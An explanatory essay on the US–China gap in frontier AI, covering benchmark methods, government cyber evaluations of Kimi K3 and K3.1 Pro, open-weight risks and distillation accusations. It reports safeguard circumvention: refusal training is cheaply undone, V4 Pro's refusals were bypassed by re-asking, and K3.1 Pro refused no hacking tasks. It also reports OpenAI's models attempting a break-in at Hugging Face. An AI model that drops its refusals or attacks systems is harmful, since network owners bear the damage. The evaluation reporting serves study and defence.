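OpenAI's gpt-oss was an American response to the Chinese models. In January 2025, days after R1's release, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August the company published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States. This is one of the clearer cases of rivalry changing what an American developer released, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because some customers wanted to run models privately. The larger of the two models scored four points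 lower than a version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had published 11 days earlier.

Meta had been the main American publisher of open weights, but it offered its new model of April 2026, Muse Spark, only as an online service. By then the strongest open models were Chinese. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

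### The reaction to K3

Two days after Moonshot announced K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to something like "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

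R1 had startled Americans mainly because it was cheap, and investors sold Nvidia's shares because they thought AI might need fewer chips. K3 gave them no such reason to sell, since it was the largest open-weight model yet and cost more to use than other Chinese models, though much less than American ones. People argued instead about whether the United States still led, whether Moonshot had copied American models, and whether criminals could use K3. Governments also evaluated K3 more quickly. British and American testers reported on it within a week, whereas CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models eight months after R1.

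The alarm over K3 was not proportional to the gap. By Epoch AI's figures, R1 had come closer to the best American model of its day than K3 did. K3 also dropped in rank from third to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". The figure comes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers. Caixin Global reported a score of 1,503 for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 was 39 points behind, at 1,464.

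Arena uses a scale like that of chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If a model leads by *d* points, the chance that a user prefers its answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For *d* = 39, 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, so P is 1 / 1.80. Users would therefore choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

The 2.7% lead is 39 points divided by 1,464, so it depends on where the scale starts. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the models would have 503 and 464 points, and the American lead would be 8.4%. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6%. In either case, users would still prefer the American answer 56% of the time.

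The lead had also grown since February 2025, when R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4%, or about 6 points, which gave o1 a 51% chance of winning a comparison between them. Neither figure is a good measure of how the models handle difficult work, because many people ask Arena's models everyday questions that both can answer well, and then choose the answer with the nicer style.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also reports the gap as a percentage. China Daily gives its estimates as 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, but does not explain what the percentages measure. If they are ratios of index scores, they have the same problem as Stanford's. The fall from 15% to 3% still shows that the Chinese models were catching up on whatever tests the analysts used. The estimates can't be compared with Stanford's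 2.7%, because that would imply that the gap more than tripled between March and May and narrowed again by the autumn.

### Measuring the gap in months

A gap in months measures how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. It doesn't depend on where a scale starts, but calculating it requires combining many tests into one measure of ability.

Epoch AI does it with a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each AI model has an ability *c*. Each test has a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

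1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model five points above that level should score about 73%. Epoch AI fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known results at once, so a model doesn't have to take every test, and nobody has to set each test's weight by hand. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

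American companies have developed every leading model on this index since 2023. In an analysis that ran to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

K3's score of 157.3 lies between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so the gap by this method is 4.4 to 5.3 months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reached the same range with an early estimate of K3's score. Using Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 found a range of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, because K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on that index.

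The two indexes differ because they contain different tests. By scaling01's count, 58% of Artificial Analysis's index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 is very good at. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests has a similar emphasis, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The list contains no serious mathematics, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. K3 had arguably almost caught up for people who want a cheap programming assistant, but not for mathematicians.

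The size of the gap in months also depends on how an analyst converts points into time, and more than one method is defensible. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. But the leading models improve by about 14 points a year, and at that rate they need almost seven months to gain 8 points.

The gap is again longer when measured by how long Chinese models will take to match the newest American one. In July scaling01 projected that they would not reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, until March 2027. That would be a gap of 11 months, compared with about five when measured by the age of the American models that Chinese ones already match. If American progress speeds up, today's Chinese models can match a fairly recent American one and still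 need a long time to match the newest. Release dates also make the gap harder to measure, because companies use models privately before announcing them. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before it was announced.

### CAISI's eight months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as good as two American models from two months earlier. A week later, CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI gave it nine tests in five fields and combined the results using a simpler method related to Epoch AI's. It weighted the fields equally and divided each field's weight among its tests. The table shows what this implies for the nine tests, with the three mathematics tests averaged.

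| Test | Task | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Scientific problems | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
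| GPQA-Diamond | Scientific questions | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics tests | Competition problems | 20% | 98% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics. It did worse on hacking, puzzles and PortBench, which together carry half of the weight. If all nine tests counted equally, these three would carry a third, and the gap would probably shrink.

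A sceptic could object that outsiders cannot check PortBench or CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2, because neither is public. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on China. The White House had told CAISI to examine Chinese models as part of a plan to win a race against them. A finding that DeepSeek is far behind suits officials who want to show that the controls work.

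Both objections have good answers. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so a private test is a fairer measure of ability even though it is harder to check. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was running properly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which favoured DeepSeek. DeepSeek had also picked its own tests, and had an even stronger interest in the outcome.

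The best check on CAISI's estimate is from Epoch AI, which is outside the government. It gives V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier, 150. CAISI was therefore about right on V4 Pro, but its case for treating V4 Pro as a measure of all Chinese AI was weaker. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.0, which implies a gap of five to six and a half months. The two models' scores are uncertain enough that their order could be wrong.

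Chinese experts are not much more optimistic than CAISI about the hard tests. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a state research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable to US models in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and using tools. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the overall gap at two to three months.

### The hacking tests

The widest gap in K3's results was in cyberattacks. On 23 July 2026, the UK and US government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack, up to full control of the target. In the other test, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in a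 sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results.

| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

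K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it had the necessary skills but did not apply them reliably. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so ordinary customers would have got much less help from those models than the testers did. K3's safeguards did not interfere with the test.

A difference of 44 percentage points need not mean a gap of years, because American models had improved at hacking very quickly that spring. On CAISI's hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 25 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, though their releases were only 11 weeks apart. In the same month as the K3 test, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks and a model almost seven months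 old on long attacks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than the four-to-seven-month range suggests. On the simulated network, it fell short of a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been the best even when it was new.

In December the British institute AISI tested K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and published the weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model could finish AISI's hardest network, although AISI had reported a week earlier that two newer OpenAI models could.

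K3.1 Pro matched a successor to Mythos Preview at hacking about six months after Mythos Preview was announced. This was faster than implied by scaling01's July forecast, which projected 11 months for general ability. Hacking is only one skill, though it is the one that most worries governments.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others run. Before release, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can usually undo that training cheaply. Often they don't need to. When V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again. K3.1 Pro refused none, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight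 AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

The gap between closed and open models is therefore the time defenders have to repair their software. Mythos 5 appeared in June and the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, so in that case defenders had about five months. That may be enough for a large company, but many hospitals and small businesses take longer to install ordinary updates.

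A short gap also limits what the American government can achieve by restricting American models. If officials keep a dangerous model from the public for eight months and an equivalent open-weight model appears after five, the restriction gives little protection in the last three months. Restrictions still delay public access, but a country that wants a longer delay would have to persuade Chinese developers to wait before they publish, or persuade the Chinese government to make them wait. China's draft export rules of October 2026 could let Chinese officials review a powerful model before its release, but they exempt models that are already public.

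The danger is easy to overstate. AISI's simulated networks had weak defences and no one monitoring them, and running a model as large as K3 takes expensive hardware or a rented server. Defenders also use open models. The Decoder reports that staff at the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. A closed model might have refused to examine the attack, because defensive work often looks like hacking.

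### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

American companies say that Chinese developers caught up partly through distillation. Distillation originally meant training a small model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Companies with closed models don't release those probabilities, so a competitor uses the models' written answers instead. It sends a closed model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. It can also use the closed model to grade answers from the competitor's model. This saves a lot of effort, because a good worked answer shows every step, while reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only on whether the result was right.

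The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it had traced them through IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. Outsiders can't examine those records, and Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports strict export controls. But it would risk embarrassment if such specific figures were wrong.

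The charge against K3 is weaker. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bans from sale to China. The Decoder's account includes no evidence for either claim. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and for 19 of those days the export order kept Anthropic's two most advanced models, presumably including Fable, off the market. In that time Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine K3, but not to build most of it. Earlier Claude models are a more likely source.

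DeepSeek has published a denial that it deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, but the denial covers only one phase of the model's training and doesn't address Anthropic's later claims. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is among the Chinese scientists who concede a broader point about originality. He told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own rather than improvements on existing approaches.

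The number of exchanges gives some idea of how much distillation could explain. DeepSeek used about 800,000 written samples in the last stages of training R1. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about four times that number, enough to make a real difference to how a model reasons, writes programs or uses tools. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. Neither set could replace the basic training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3.

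Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation is one of several explanations that scaling01 considers. Following is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. Developers can also aim their training at well-known tests, and looking only at the fastest-improving Chinese companies exaggerates the trend. The steady gap of several months doesn't show whether Chinese developers relied on distillation, because a developer that copied other models' answers would stay a little behind those models, and so would one that reproduced published research.

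K3's poor hacking scores at first seemed to support the accusation. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general programming but little about breaking into computers. V4 Pro had the same weakness. Then K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts access to because of its hacking skills. Moonshot could hardly have copied those skills from answers that most customers can't see, so it must have developed much of K3.1 Pro's ability some other way.
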